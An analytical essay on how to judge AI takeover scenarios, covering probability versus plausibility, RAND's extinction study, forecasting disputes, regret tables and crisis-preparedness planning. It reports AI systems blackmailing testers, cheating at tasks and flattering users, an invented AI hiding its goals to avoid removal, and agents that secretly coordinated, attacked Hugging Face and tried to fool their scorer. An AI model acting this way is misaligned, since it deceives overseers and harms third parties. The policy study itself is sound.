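The objection that each added detail makes a story less likely is also weaker once the writer has separated the essential details from the incidental ones. The story doesn't depend on the size of the country or the exact year, only on four essential assumptions. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, there is a 41% chance that all four are true. If each has a 50% chance, that falls to about 6%. Readers will still disagree, but about whether governments lose the ability to manage without AI rather than about pensions.

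### What remains of the dilemma

The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Some essential assumptions have consequences that people can check early, as with the payments, but others don't. Yudkowsky and Soares have already done much of the sorting for Sable. They offer several other ways the story could begin, including one in which AI progress stalls for years and one in which it never makes a sudden leap. They also tell readers that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. Those arguments are about what training does to an AI's goals and what a superintelligence could do, and the second claim is very hard to test before a superintelligence exists.

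People disagree about how to interpret the some evidence there is about AI systems' goals. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI systems blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming tasks or flattered users excessively, and argue that alien drives would be expected to produce such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that all these behaviours are distinctly human. They may be right, but a takeover story doesn't usually need alien goals. Alder would be just as hard to remove if it wanted to stay in office for the same reasons a human official might. The story's essential assumption is that the AI has goals its makers did not intend and hides them.

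Writers could also abuse the distinction between essential and interchangeable details by deciding afterwards that every failed detail was interchangeable, which would make the story as untestable as Barnett and colleagues fear. Writers have to mark which details are essential before events unfold, and should include at least one essential assumption that events could contradict within a few years. Marking the details doesn't stop readers from picturing the unpaid pensions and finding the whole story more likely as a result. A takeover story therefore needs enough detail for readers to find and dispute each essential assumption, but further detail may make the ending seem more likely than the writer believes it is.

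## Does a takeover scenario need a probability?

A writer who worries that a vivid story will sound too likely could include a probability. Public figures already give probabilities for AI catastrophe. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may include outcomes that most people survive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the view that such figures are only gut feelings.

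Scenario planners have argued since the 1970s about whether to assign probabilities to their scenarios. Some refuse to, while others, such as Stephen Millett, prefer to write plausible stories first and then give each one a subjective probability. The case for probabilities is practical, because without them an electricity regulator may divide its budget by habit or by which story was the most frightening.

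### Why Shell left the numbers out

Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde write in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* that Shell avoided probabilities because assigning them requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. These probabilities have to add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for an outcome that nobody thought of. Planners who look decades ahead expect to have missed some outcomes. Users of cross-impact analysis can't avoid the problem, since their calculations start from probabilities.

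Shell's objection is weaker when the forecast is about whether takeover happens at all. AI either takes lasting control by 2040 or it doesn't, so a forecaster can divide 100% between those two outcomes without imagining every route to takeover, much as Cotra did when she gave 0.5% to loss of control in 2026. The forecaster still has to allow for unimagined routes, but only when choosing that single number. The objection does apply to dividing 100% among RAND's eight scenarios, because most possible futures match none of them.

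*Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2016) gives another reason Shell avoided probabilities, citing its former chief economist, Michael Jefferson. People focused on the numbers, and once they had seen a low probability, they lost interest in working through a future that could do great damage. The same applies to takeover stories. A finance minister who reads "0.5%" at the top of the page may never reach the part where nobody on the staff can pay the pensions.

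Ramírez and Selin reviewed the dispute in 2014 and thought it reflected differences of temperament as well as logic. People who like quantities, hope to get close to prediction and see scenario work as a science tend to prefer probability. Those who see scenario work as an art, and doubt that anyone can predict much, tend to prefer plausibility. Ramírez and Selin found that each camp often overlooked how useful the other's approach could be.

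### Grading surprise

Planners who reject probability still need some way to grade possibilities. Derbyshire thinks they could have taken one from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who wrote to Jefferson in the 1980s of an "essential unity" between his own ideas and Shell's scenarios. Shackle graded an outcome by how surprised a person would be if it happened, supposing they still saw the world as they do now. The scale runs from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum for one that seems impossible.

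Suppose the electricity regulator has listed three outcomes of letting an AI run the grid, and a colleague suggests a fourth. Surprise is scored from 0 to 10, and the numbers here are invented.

| What happens over five years | Probability before | Probability after | Surprise before | Surprise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI runs the grid well | 70% | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| The AI fails a safety test and the regulator withdraws it | 20% | 19% | 0 | 0 |
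| Hackers use the AI to cause blackouts | 10% | 9.5% | 4 | 4 |
| The AI takes control of the grid and keeps it | not listed | 5% | not listed | 7 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | none | none |

The regulator had to lower the other three probabilities when it added the fourth outcome. It did not have to change its surprise ratings, because they don't have to sum to a fixed total. Shackle thought this was a great advantage, because he believed that thinking of a new possibility does not make the old ones less possible.

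Shackle was right about possibility, but the falling probabilities may not be a fault. If the regulator had overlooked takeover, its 70% was too high and should come down. The regulator could also have kept 5% in reserve for "something else" and given that to the new outcome. Shackle replied that by keeping a reserve, the regulator only admits that its list is incomplete. That is true, and nobody can say whether the reserve should be 5% or 40%. But the surprise scale only makes missing outcomes easier to add, and doesn't reveal them either.

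The scale also discards information that the regulator needs. The first two outcomes both have a surprise of zero, although the regulator thinks one is three and a half times as likely as the other. These equal scores don't help it decide how many engineers to keep on the payroll in case it withdraws the AI.

Shackle had a method for making decisions without probabilities. For each option, the decision-maker picks the gain and the loss that most catch her attention, given their size and how surprising they would be. She then compares these pairs, which Shackle called **focus outcomes**. If the regulator approves the AI, the gain that stands out is cheap electricity. The loss might be the blackouts or the takeover, depending on how much extra surprise the regulator will overlook for a much larger loss. Shackle left that judgement to the individual, so his method doesn't help with the hardest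 part of assessing a takeover scenario.

Shackle's deeper reason for distrusting probability was that some decisions change the circumstances in which they are made, so nobody can repeat them to learn the odds, as people can by tossing a coin. He called these **crucial decisions**. Handing the grid to an AI that might never give it back would be one. Defenders of subjective probability accept that such decisions have no record of past trials, but answer that a person can still have a degree of belief and will show it in her choices.

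Yet two people can have the same degree of belief for different reasons. Derbyshire and colleagues illustrate this with Miss Julie, who is asked to bet on three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match well and expects it to be close. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that a professional is playing an amateur, but not which is which. She gives each player a 50% chance in all three matches, though many people in her position would bet only on the first. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a judgement its weight, and Derbyshire and colleagues propose that planners rank their uncertainties by weight instead of probability.

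Forecasters of takeover could report both a probability and how much evidence supports it. A 5% from someone who has spent years testing whether AI systems deceive their overseers differs from a 5% from someone who thinks takeover is unlikely but has little to go on. The third match suggests a way to tell them apart. Miss Julie knows that one player is a professional but not which one, so learning the name would move her estimate from 50% to nearly 0% or 100%. A forecaster could likewise name the discovery that would move their estimate the most, and say how far.

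### When is a story plausible enough?

Planners who settle for plausibility have to distinguish a plausible story from one that is merely well told. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013) consider a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to call it "occurrable". They list indications that a reader can look for and illustrate them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona.

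The same standard applies to Alder, the invented AI that a finance ministry could not replace. Its story is more plausible if an organisation has already lost the ability to work without a supplier's software, and if an AI system has already given its overseers a false reason for something it did. Each essential assumption needs its own evidence, and a story is only as plausible as the weakest of them. Plausibility also depends on when the story is set. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of making humanity lose control. A story set next month would need evidence against that finding, while one set in 2032 would need an account of how AI systems became much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

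Other definitions of plausibility require less evidence. *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible* cites one by Bosch, in which a plausible theory agrees with practical findings, with people's thoughts and feelings, and with the opinions and cultural categories of others. NASA's leaders could have used the last two parts of that definition to defend their rejection of commercial spaceflight in 2006, because nearly everyone they worked with agreed with them.

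Eidinow and Ramirez believe that artistry helps make a story plausible, and they consider this a strength. A well-made scenario can help people see a decision differently. But Eidinow and Ramirez also give evidence for the criticism that judging scenarios by plausibility favors good storytelling. One of the earliest meanings of "plausibility," from 1558, was a disposition to approve, and they say that plausibility lent itself from the beginning to what people now call spin.

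Eidinow and Ramirez describe plausibility as something people build in conversation, and they compare the process to debugging software. One person tells a story, another objects, and the first revises it until both are satisfied and can try it on a third person. The comparison is a little generous, because running software shows whether it works, while a listener may stop objecting to a story just because the writer has added a convincing motive. Readers' comments on the drafts of *AI 2027* probably removed some real mistakes and also made the remaining ones harder to notice. A better test is to have people who doubt the story check its steps against physical facts.

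### RAND checks the last step

Three researchers at RAND did this in 2025 for the most extreme ending, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical about extinction by AI, and they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A collapse of civilisation that left survivors did not count.

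They examined three routes:

- *Nuclear war.* Even an AI that launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.
- *Disease.* A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100%. The AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
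- *Climate change.* People could survive ordinary warming by moving, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable.

The hypothesis did not fully hold. The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but possible, and that it could not happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

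A pathogen that killed 99.9999% of people would still leave about 8,000, so a writer who ends a story with a plague and no survivors has to explain what happened in the places that closed their borders. The climate route would require a large chemical industry to run for some time without inspectors noticing, and governments could look for one.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory replies that the study examined the easy part. An AI that already had control could order some people to make weapons and use them on the rest, and it might have billions of years to do so. This is a good objection to treating the study as a verdict on takeover. The isolated communities and the inspectors are obstacles only while people can still resist. Once a story has explained how people lost that ability, RAND's obstacles mostly disappear, and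 a story that hasn't explained it has a gap well before the extinction step. Many takeovers would not involve extinction in any case, as with Alder, which kills nobody.

Vermeer's team used no probabilities and doubted that extinction forecasts, which often fall between 0% and 10% by 2100, would help policymakers much. But Vermeer also rejects shutting down AI development, which he says makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits. That argument assumes the risk is fairly low, since someone who cared a great deal about the benefits but put the chance of extinction at 50% would presumably want to stop. His other advice doesn't depend on this assumption, because fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics would all be worth having even if AI never threatened anyone.

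### Are the numbers good enough for governments?

The best-known criticism of such forecasts is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They object to governments using the forecasts to justify costly restrictions, but not to people making forecasts. They argue that a government owes its citizens reasons they can examine, and that a probability alone isn't such a reason.

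A probability of AI takeover could be based on past cases, a theory or forecasters' judgement. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of AI extinction. Astronomers have never recorded an impact large enough to end civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small ones and know enough physics to extrapolate. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and they disagree enormously. In a months-long tournament in 2022, in which participants tried to persuade one another, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters were close to zero.

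Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't show whether to trust their forecasts of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

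That figure is so large partly because Narayanan and Kapoor score every forecast together, and only about one in a hundred of the imagined events is rare enough for the two forecasters to disagree. Someone who looked only at the low forecasts would need far fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, there is already reason to suspect the forecasts are too high, because accurate ones would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So people can detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks. But Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that a good record on 300 rare floods and bankruptcies is little evidence that a forecaster will be right about AI.

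In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, defended numerical forecasts. She points out that everyone makes claims about the future, and that Narayanan and Kapoor make theirs in words such as "negligible", which readers interpret differently. Unusual events can also be worth forecasting. Metaculus's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. This is a fair example of what numbers add, but forecasters could watch the troops gathering and found out within months who was right.

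Her most interesting argument is about how people would change their minds. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at about one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Both consider a cyberattack, made possible by AI, that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The worrier thinks the attack has an 80% chance of happening and, if it did, would raise their estimate of the risk only to 10.2%. The sceptic gives the attack a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. They can both watch for the attack without waiting to see whether the world ends.

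But the sceptic's numbers contradict one another. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by one in a thousand, is already one in 100,000, which is ten times the risk the sceptic started with. Hickman doesn't seem to have noticed the error, but it helps her case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely" and then "a bit more worried".

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to governments is less convincing. They want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high. The same reader pointed out that they call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase" the risk, which is a claim about a probability they say nobody can estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people who want to limit others' freedom have the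 burden of proof, which is a respectable political principle but doesn't reduce the danger.

### Using forecasts to choose scenarios

A more recent RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), advises governments to treat forecasts of AGI as "scenario-structuring tools". Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They ask whether it is plausible, whether it would matter, and whether they are unprepared. Similarly, an agency can use a forecast that AGI might arrive by 2029 to identify a scenario it has neglected, even if nobody trusts the date. Language models wrote most of the review's text, which the researchers directed and checked.

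Sarma and colleagues give two reasons for this modest role. Since AGI has not arrived by their definition, nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. A forecast alone is also little help in making a decision. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would lower that to 10% or leave it unchanged. The researchers recommend asking conditional questions instead. Alder's ministry might ask how likely it is that staff could still make the payments in 2031 if they practise every year, and how likely it is if they never practise.

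A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related difficulty with forecasts of AI catastrophe. An astronomer can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making products people will buy. Two forecasters who say 2% and 20% may agree about the technology and disagree only about how hard people will try to make it safe. Asking both for a probability that assumes the same level of safety effort would show whether this is the case.

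The comparison with Taiwan has limits. Planners can't prepare for every disaster they can imagine, so the standard of plausibility has to rule some out. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that governments rightly spend little time on alien invasion, even though it would certainly matter and they are unprepared for it. An official who plans for an AI takeover but not for an alien invasion has made a rough judgement of probability, whether or not she writes it down.

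### Where the size of the number matters

Some decisions require at least a rough probability. One is how to divide a fixed budget between different dangers, such as AI takeover and cyberattacks by criminals. Another is whether to accept a precaution that does serious harm of its own. Stopping AI development, for example, might prevent a takeover but would also delay new medicines, so whoever decides must weigh the certain harm of the delay against the possible harm of a takeover. That decision depends on how likely they think a takeover is, even if they don't give a number, and leaving the number out makes their judgement harder for others to check.

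Relative probabilities are sometimes enough. Suppose an agency has already set aside money to prevent takeover and must choose between guarding against a model escaping from a laboratory and guarding against ministries slowly becoming dependent on AI. It needs to know which is likelier, how bad each would be and how much the money would help, but not whether the total risk is 1% or 10%.

Many yes-or-no decisions depend only on whether the risk is above some threshold, which is set by what the precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. Practising manual payments once a year is cheap and would also help in an ordinary computer failure, so its threshold is very low. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Both would take a precaution that was worth taking at any risk above 0.1%, and both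 would refuse one that was worth taking only above 10%. Their disagreement would matter only if the threshold fell between their two estimates, as it might for something as costly as a long pause in AI development.

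## How does a scenario test a decision?

A government still has to choose a policy when some of its advisers put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% and others put it at 3%. It can start by working out how each policy would fare in each of a set of scenarios. Planners call this a **stress test** when the scenario is demanding enough to show where a plan fails. RAND developed two other procedures that start with the plan. In assumption-based planning, people look for the beliefs the plan depends on. In robust decision making, they use a computer to search for the conditions under which it fails.

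### Three policies in three futures

Suppose the government is choosing between doing little, building the capacity to respond to an AI emergency, and halting the development of more capable AI. It considers three futures: AI progress plateaus, AI spreads gradually through the economy, or AI systems attempt a takeover. The losses below are invented, and lower is better. The figure in brackets is the **regret**, which is the policy's loss minus the smallest loss any of the policies has in the same future.

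| Policy | Plateau | Gradual spread | Takeover attempt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 0 (0) | 5 (2) | 100 (90) | 90 |
| Build response capacity | 5 (5) | 3 (0) | 40 (30) | 30 |
| Halt development | 40 (40) | 30 (27) | 10 (0) | 40 |

The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is response capacity. Capacity is a **robust option**, a choice that does acceptably across many scenarios even if it is best in none. In this example, capacity is best in one scenario. Comparing only the worst losses would have produced a tie between capacity and a halt, whose worst losses are both 40.

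The rule needs no probabilities, but the government may still care how likely a takeover attempt is. Leave out gradual spread, and let p be the probability of a takeover attempt and 1 − p the probability of a plateau. The average losses are then:

- Do little: 100p
- Build response capacity: 5(1 − p) + 40p = 5 + 35p
- Halt development: 40(1 − p) + 10p = 40 − 30p

Doing little is best if p is below 5/65, or about 8%. Capacity is best from there up to 35/65, or about 54%, and halting is best above that. The government only has to decide which range p falls in. An adviser who puts p at 0.38% and one who puts it at 3% would both recommend doing little. Minimax regret would still select capacity, because it doesn't depend on how likely the takeover is.

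The answer depends even more on the stakes. In the table, a takeover attempt after doing little is only two and a half times as bad as halting AI development and then learning that progress would have stalled anyway. Someone who thinks people could permanently lose control of their future would reject that ratio. Multiplying the takeover losses by 100 raises the largest regret to 9,000 for doing little and 3,000 for building capacity but leaves it at 40 for halting, which makes halting the clear choice by that measure. It also lowers the switching probabilities to about 0.08% and 1.2%, so the adviser who says 0.38% would now build capacity and the one who says 3% would halt.

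If the takeover losses rise by just over a third, the regret for capacity passes 40 and the minimax regret choice switches from capacity to a halt. The choice of scenarios matters as much. Without the takeover column, doing little wins with a largest regret of 2, so officials who used a set like the older British one could have chosen to do little without anyone arguing for it.

A table like this is therefore a poor way to prove that a policy is right. It is more useful for finding out why people disagree, because each person has to write down how bad they think a takeover would be, how much would be lost in a halt, and how well each policy would work.

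### What does the plan take for granted?

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army. The Army had been planning by extrapolating current trends, which worked tolerably during the Cold War but stopped working when the Soviet Union collapsed. Here are the method's five steps for the electricity regulator that wants to let an AI run the national grid.

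1. *List the important assumptions.* An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly when it failed. The regulator assumes that safety tests would reveal an AI's hidden goals, and that engineers could take back the grid within a day.
2. *Find the vulnerable ones.* These are assumptions that some plausible event could overturn within the period of the plan. Engineers might lose their skills after five years of watching an AI do the work.
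3. *Define signposts*, events that would show an assumption becoming more or less safe.
4. *Define shaping actions*, which affect whether the assumption fails. The regulator could pay for better tests.
5. *Define hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. The regulator could make engineers run the grid by hand for one weekend a year.

Dewar and colleagues use a picnic to explain hedging. Moving the barbecue under the eaves saves the hot dogs if it rains, though it doesn't prevent the rain.

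The second step takes the most imagination. For the Army, the researchers asked 16 people at RAND to suppose they had been asleep for 30 years and had to guess what the Army was now for. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. One person asked whether the United Nations had become a cohesive body with enough military power to enforce its decisions. The questions showed which changes these people thought possible, without requiring them to predict any. Officials planning for AI could try the same exercise with a period shorter than 30 years.

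Dewar and colleagues also warn against dismissing unlikely failures too early. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Planners could think of several ways for that to end, including an invasion or a request from the Europeans to leave. It ended because the Soviet threat disappeared, which would not have seemed the most plausible way.

Some assumptions are hard to list because nobody remembers making them. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a page about Dewar's later book on the method, says that unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that leaders had "forgotten" they were making. This is what went wrong in the story of Alder, the AI that a finance ministry could not replace. The staff forgot how to make payments, though no minister ever decided that they should. The method can't guarantee that anyone will notice such an assumption, and the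 researchers concede that matching possible changes to assumptions remains a creative process. An outsider who asks what would happen if the software stopped may be more useful than another AI expert.

### Searching for the conditions of failure

Assumption-based planning relies on people to imagine how a plan might fail. **Robust decision making** gives part of that work to a computer. Analysts run a model of a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, the aim is to find the key characteristics that separate futures in which the plan succeeds from those in which it fails, and then to find steps that would help it succeed in more of them.

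Scenario planning usually starts with stories, as it did at Shell, where planners wrote them and then asked managers what they would do in them. In robust decision making, the analyst starts with a plan, finds the conditions under which it fails, and uses those conditions to decide which stories are worth writing.

Suppose Alder's ministry plans to make payments by hand if it ever has to remove the AI. Its staff might need anywhere from 1 to 30 days to restart payments, and the country might be able to go without them for anywhere from 1 to 14 days. That makes 420 combinations, and the plan fails in the 315 where restarting takes longer than the country can wait. These include every combination in which the staff need more than two weeks. That result is more informative than the overall failure rate of 75%, which is not a probability because nobody has shown that the combinations are equally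 likely.

If yearly practice halved the time needed, the plan would fail in 210 combinations, or half of them. The ministry would learn that practice helps but is not enough by itself, and could look for a way to help the country wait longer, such as an emergency fund that pays pensions through the banks.

Real studies have many more uncertain factors, so analysts use algorithms to find the pattern. Robert Lempert of RAND describes a test of the Sacramento region's 2016 transport plan. The plan relied on targeted investment and more compact growth to improve mobility and equity while cutting greenhouse gases by 2035. His team tested it against many possible futures to find its main vulnerabilities and possible responses. They could do this because the agency already had a model of how people travel, and they fitted a simpler model to it.

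Nobody has a comparable model of how a superhuman AI would react to a policy. RAND recommends robust decision making for **deep uncertainty**, in which people do not know or cannot agree on the best model or on how likely future events are. But an analyst can only vary what the model contains, so even ten thousand runs will not reveal a danger that the programmer left out. For takeover, the method seems better suited to the more ordinary parts of the problem, such as how fast staff could restore payments or operators could shut down a data centre.

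### Writing the story in which the policy works

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed a test called **scenario scrutiny**, in which someone who favours a policy tries to write a plausible story where it makes the world better. At each step the writer asks "what happens next?" and "is the world in equilibrium?" The world is in equilibrium if nobody could serve their own interests better by acting differently. A story in which two rivals sign a treaty and neither looks for a way round it would usually not meet this condition. Games help with the equilibrium question because players tend to pursue the interests of their roles.

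Some policies fail because their supporters never thought through what would happen next. The team quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do if it beat China to artificial general intelligence by a year. Would it sabotage Chinese laboratories, offer China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up? Supporters of retraining displaced workers face a similar problem if AI soon learns the new jobs too.

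Other policies are sensible but have little effect on the danger in the story. The team's example is a law, passed in 2026, that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. At one point in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does not know whether its most capable AI is trustworthy, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The law would not help much with the decision OpenBrain faces then. Its supporters could reply that they are worried about other dangers, or that the law is one part of a larger package. The team accepts both replies but suggests that supporters write a story in which the law does matter and see how far they have to twist events to do so.

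The test also led the team to add the crash programme for verification technology to *AI 2040*, and they say this changed their current policy priorities too.

One reader objected that the equilibrium question fails for leaders who act on impulse. For example, a televised insult from Xi Jinping might shift American AI policy even though neither country's interests had changed. The team had partly allowed for this in a footnote, where they acknowledged that people do not always act in their own best interests and asked the writer to explain why when they don't.

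The team compares a story in which a policy succeeds to the blueprint that a construction firm has to submit with its bid. A client would not award the contract for the blueprint alone, but would be foolish to hire a firm that couldn't draw one. The comparison seems about right, though an imaginative writer can probably write a happy ending for almost any policy. A harder test would be to ask an opponent of the policy for a plausible story in which governments adopt it and it fails.

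The team admits that scenario scrutiny has drawbacks. A story distracts readers with minor details, makes writers overconfident, and takes a busy official longer to read than a list of principles. Writers can also become so attached to one future that they recommend policies that work only in that future, and the team thinks this may be the biggest risk. It therefore recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible futures, and suggests writing several scenarios to find them. It also suspects that scenario scrutiny is rare because few people want to expose the faults of their own favourite policies.

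### What would "response capacity" consist of?

The second row of the regret table lists only "build response capacity", which is too vague. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to specify what a government would have to be able to do. They think governments prepare too narrowly for whichever danger seems most likely. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting preparations did not allow for a virus like COVID-19 that spreads through people without symptoms.

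The paper's method crosses a list of crises with a list of capabilities. The crises fall into four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats that involve AI, and cyber threats that involve AI. Each class has three axes with two options each, which gives eight combinations. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself. Four classes of eight should make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

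A capability is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each crisis, a rater decides whether the crisis calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

The team listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice, so the results mainly illustrate what the method could produce. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities that would decisively change the outcome. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of the scenarios and cutting off deployed AI in 32%. A government that relied on the first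 ranking might therefore coordinate well but be unable to cut off deployed AI.

Mengesha and colleagues judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities, and that loss of control was the hardest class of scenario to handle without preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once. If a government had an independent 80% chance of having each one ready, it would have all 12 only about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). Ranking single capabilities is therefore less useful, because the best one may achieve nothing without the other 11. But a very small team judged which capabilities were necessary, and a larger panel might find substitutes.

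The team describes some capabilities as "no-regret", but it uses the term differently from the table above. Its library contains only crises, with no future in which AI progress stalls and the equipment goes unused, so the matrix can't show whether a capability is worth its cost. The team did compare its crises with the British government's 2026 scenarios and found that each could occur in at least two of the five, though most of them fit poorly in the one called "Slow Burn".

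They acknowledge other limits. They gave the ratings themselves, and they did not weight the scenarios by likelihood, so a kind of crisis counts for more if more of the scenarios are about it. The US government, for example, once derived a list of emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. Their most practical advice, which depends little on the ratings, is that a government could decide now which institution would lead in each kind of AI crisis. This would cost almost nothing.

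### Steps that both camps want

Another way to look for robust options is to ask people who expect very different futures what they would do. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world within about a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to spread gradually, as those of electricity and the internet did. Some of them spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. In November 2025, the two groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

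Both camps want developers to disclose their safety measures, and outside auditors to test AI systems during and at the end of training. They want more technical experts in government and stronger protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers. They also agree that governments should watch for a company whose AI is rapidly improving itself in secret.

For the electricity regulator, the most useful point of agreement is that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems. The regulator asked whether AI agents may run the grid without a person approving each action, and both camps would say no for now. The *AI 2027* camp adds that this might change once someone has rigorously shown that a system is safe, which they consider a long way off.

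Agreement between two camps is weaker evidence than it looks, since both could be wrong in the same way. Their shared predictions already look less secure. In the essay, everyone in both camps thought AI that could match top human experts at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029, but a year later the *AI 2027* side was forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The policies have held up better, because audits and whistleblowers become more urgent if AI arrives earlier and not much more expensive if it arrives later.

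The shared steps may still be too weak. *AI 2027* predicts that most ways of controlling AI will fail as it becomes superhuman, unless researchers first learn to give it the right goals. In the regret table, the robust option still loses 40 in a takeover attempt. Its authors have since called for an industry-wide pause, which is not on the shared list and is the kind of costly restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor have opposed. A government can start on the robust options while the argument continues, but the dispute over a pause is still about probabilities and stakes.

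At the end of the essay, the two camps said they were working on measurements that would show early on which of their scenarios was coming true.

### Signposts and the break-in at Hugging Face

A **signpost** is an observable event, named in advance, that shows which scenario the world is approaching. Dewar and colleagues tie each signpost to a particular assumption and say that it must be unambiguous and genuine. They found it harder to make signposts unambiguous than genuine. In one of the Army's imagined futures, the United Nations took over from the United States as the world's policeman. One UN peacekeeping mission would not show that this was happening, and even seven in a row might not.

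Dewar and colleagues take their business example from a book by Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a platform at the Troll gas field that would cost billions of dollars. The plan assumed that gas would stay expensive. The price could fall if relations with Moscow improved and Western Europe dropped an informal limit on Soviet gas, so Shell's planners watched for reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Schwartz doesn't say what Shell did when Gorbachev took power, but Dewar and colleagues presume that it followed its plan.

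AI developers got a more dramatic warning in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a message board. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They already knew how to work out the answers to their tasks, and seem mainly to have been looking for ways to fool the program that scored them.

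People who knew about the attack drew very different conclusions from it.

- *A step towards takeover.* Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, compares it with the single agents that had been cheating on tests six months earlier, and says it feels "more than 50% of the way" from there to takeover. She is describing how far AI behaviour has moved, not giving a probability. She also fears that later agents will hide their tracks better.
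- *A normal accident.* The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares it to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that infected about a tenth of the internet in 1988. It recommends building the capacity to respond to such accidents instead of banning kinds of experiments. It appeared nine days before the investigators reported the number of agents.
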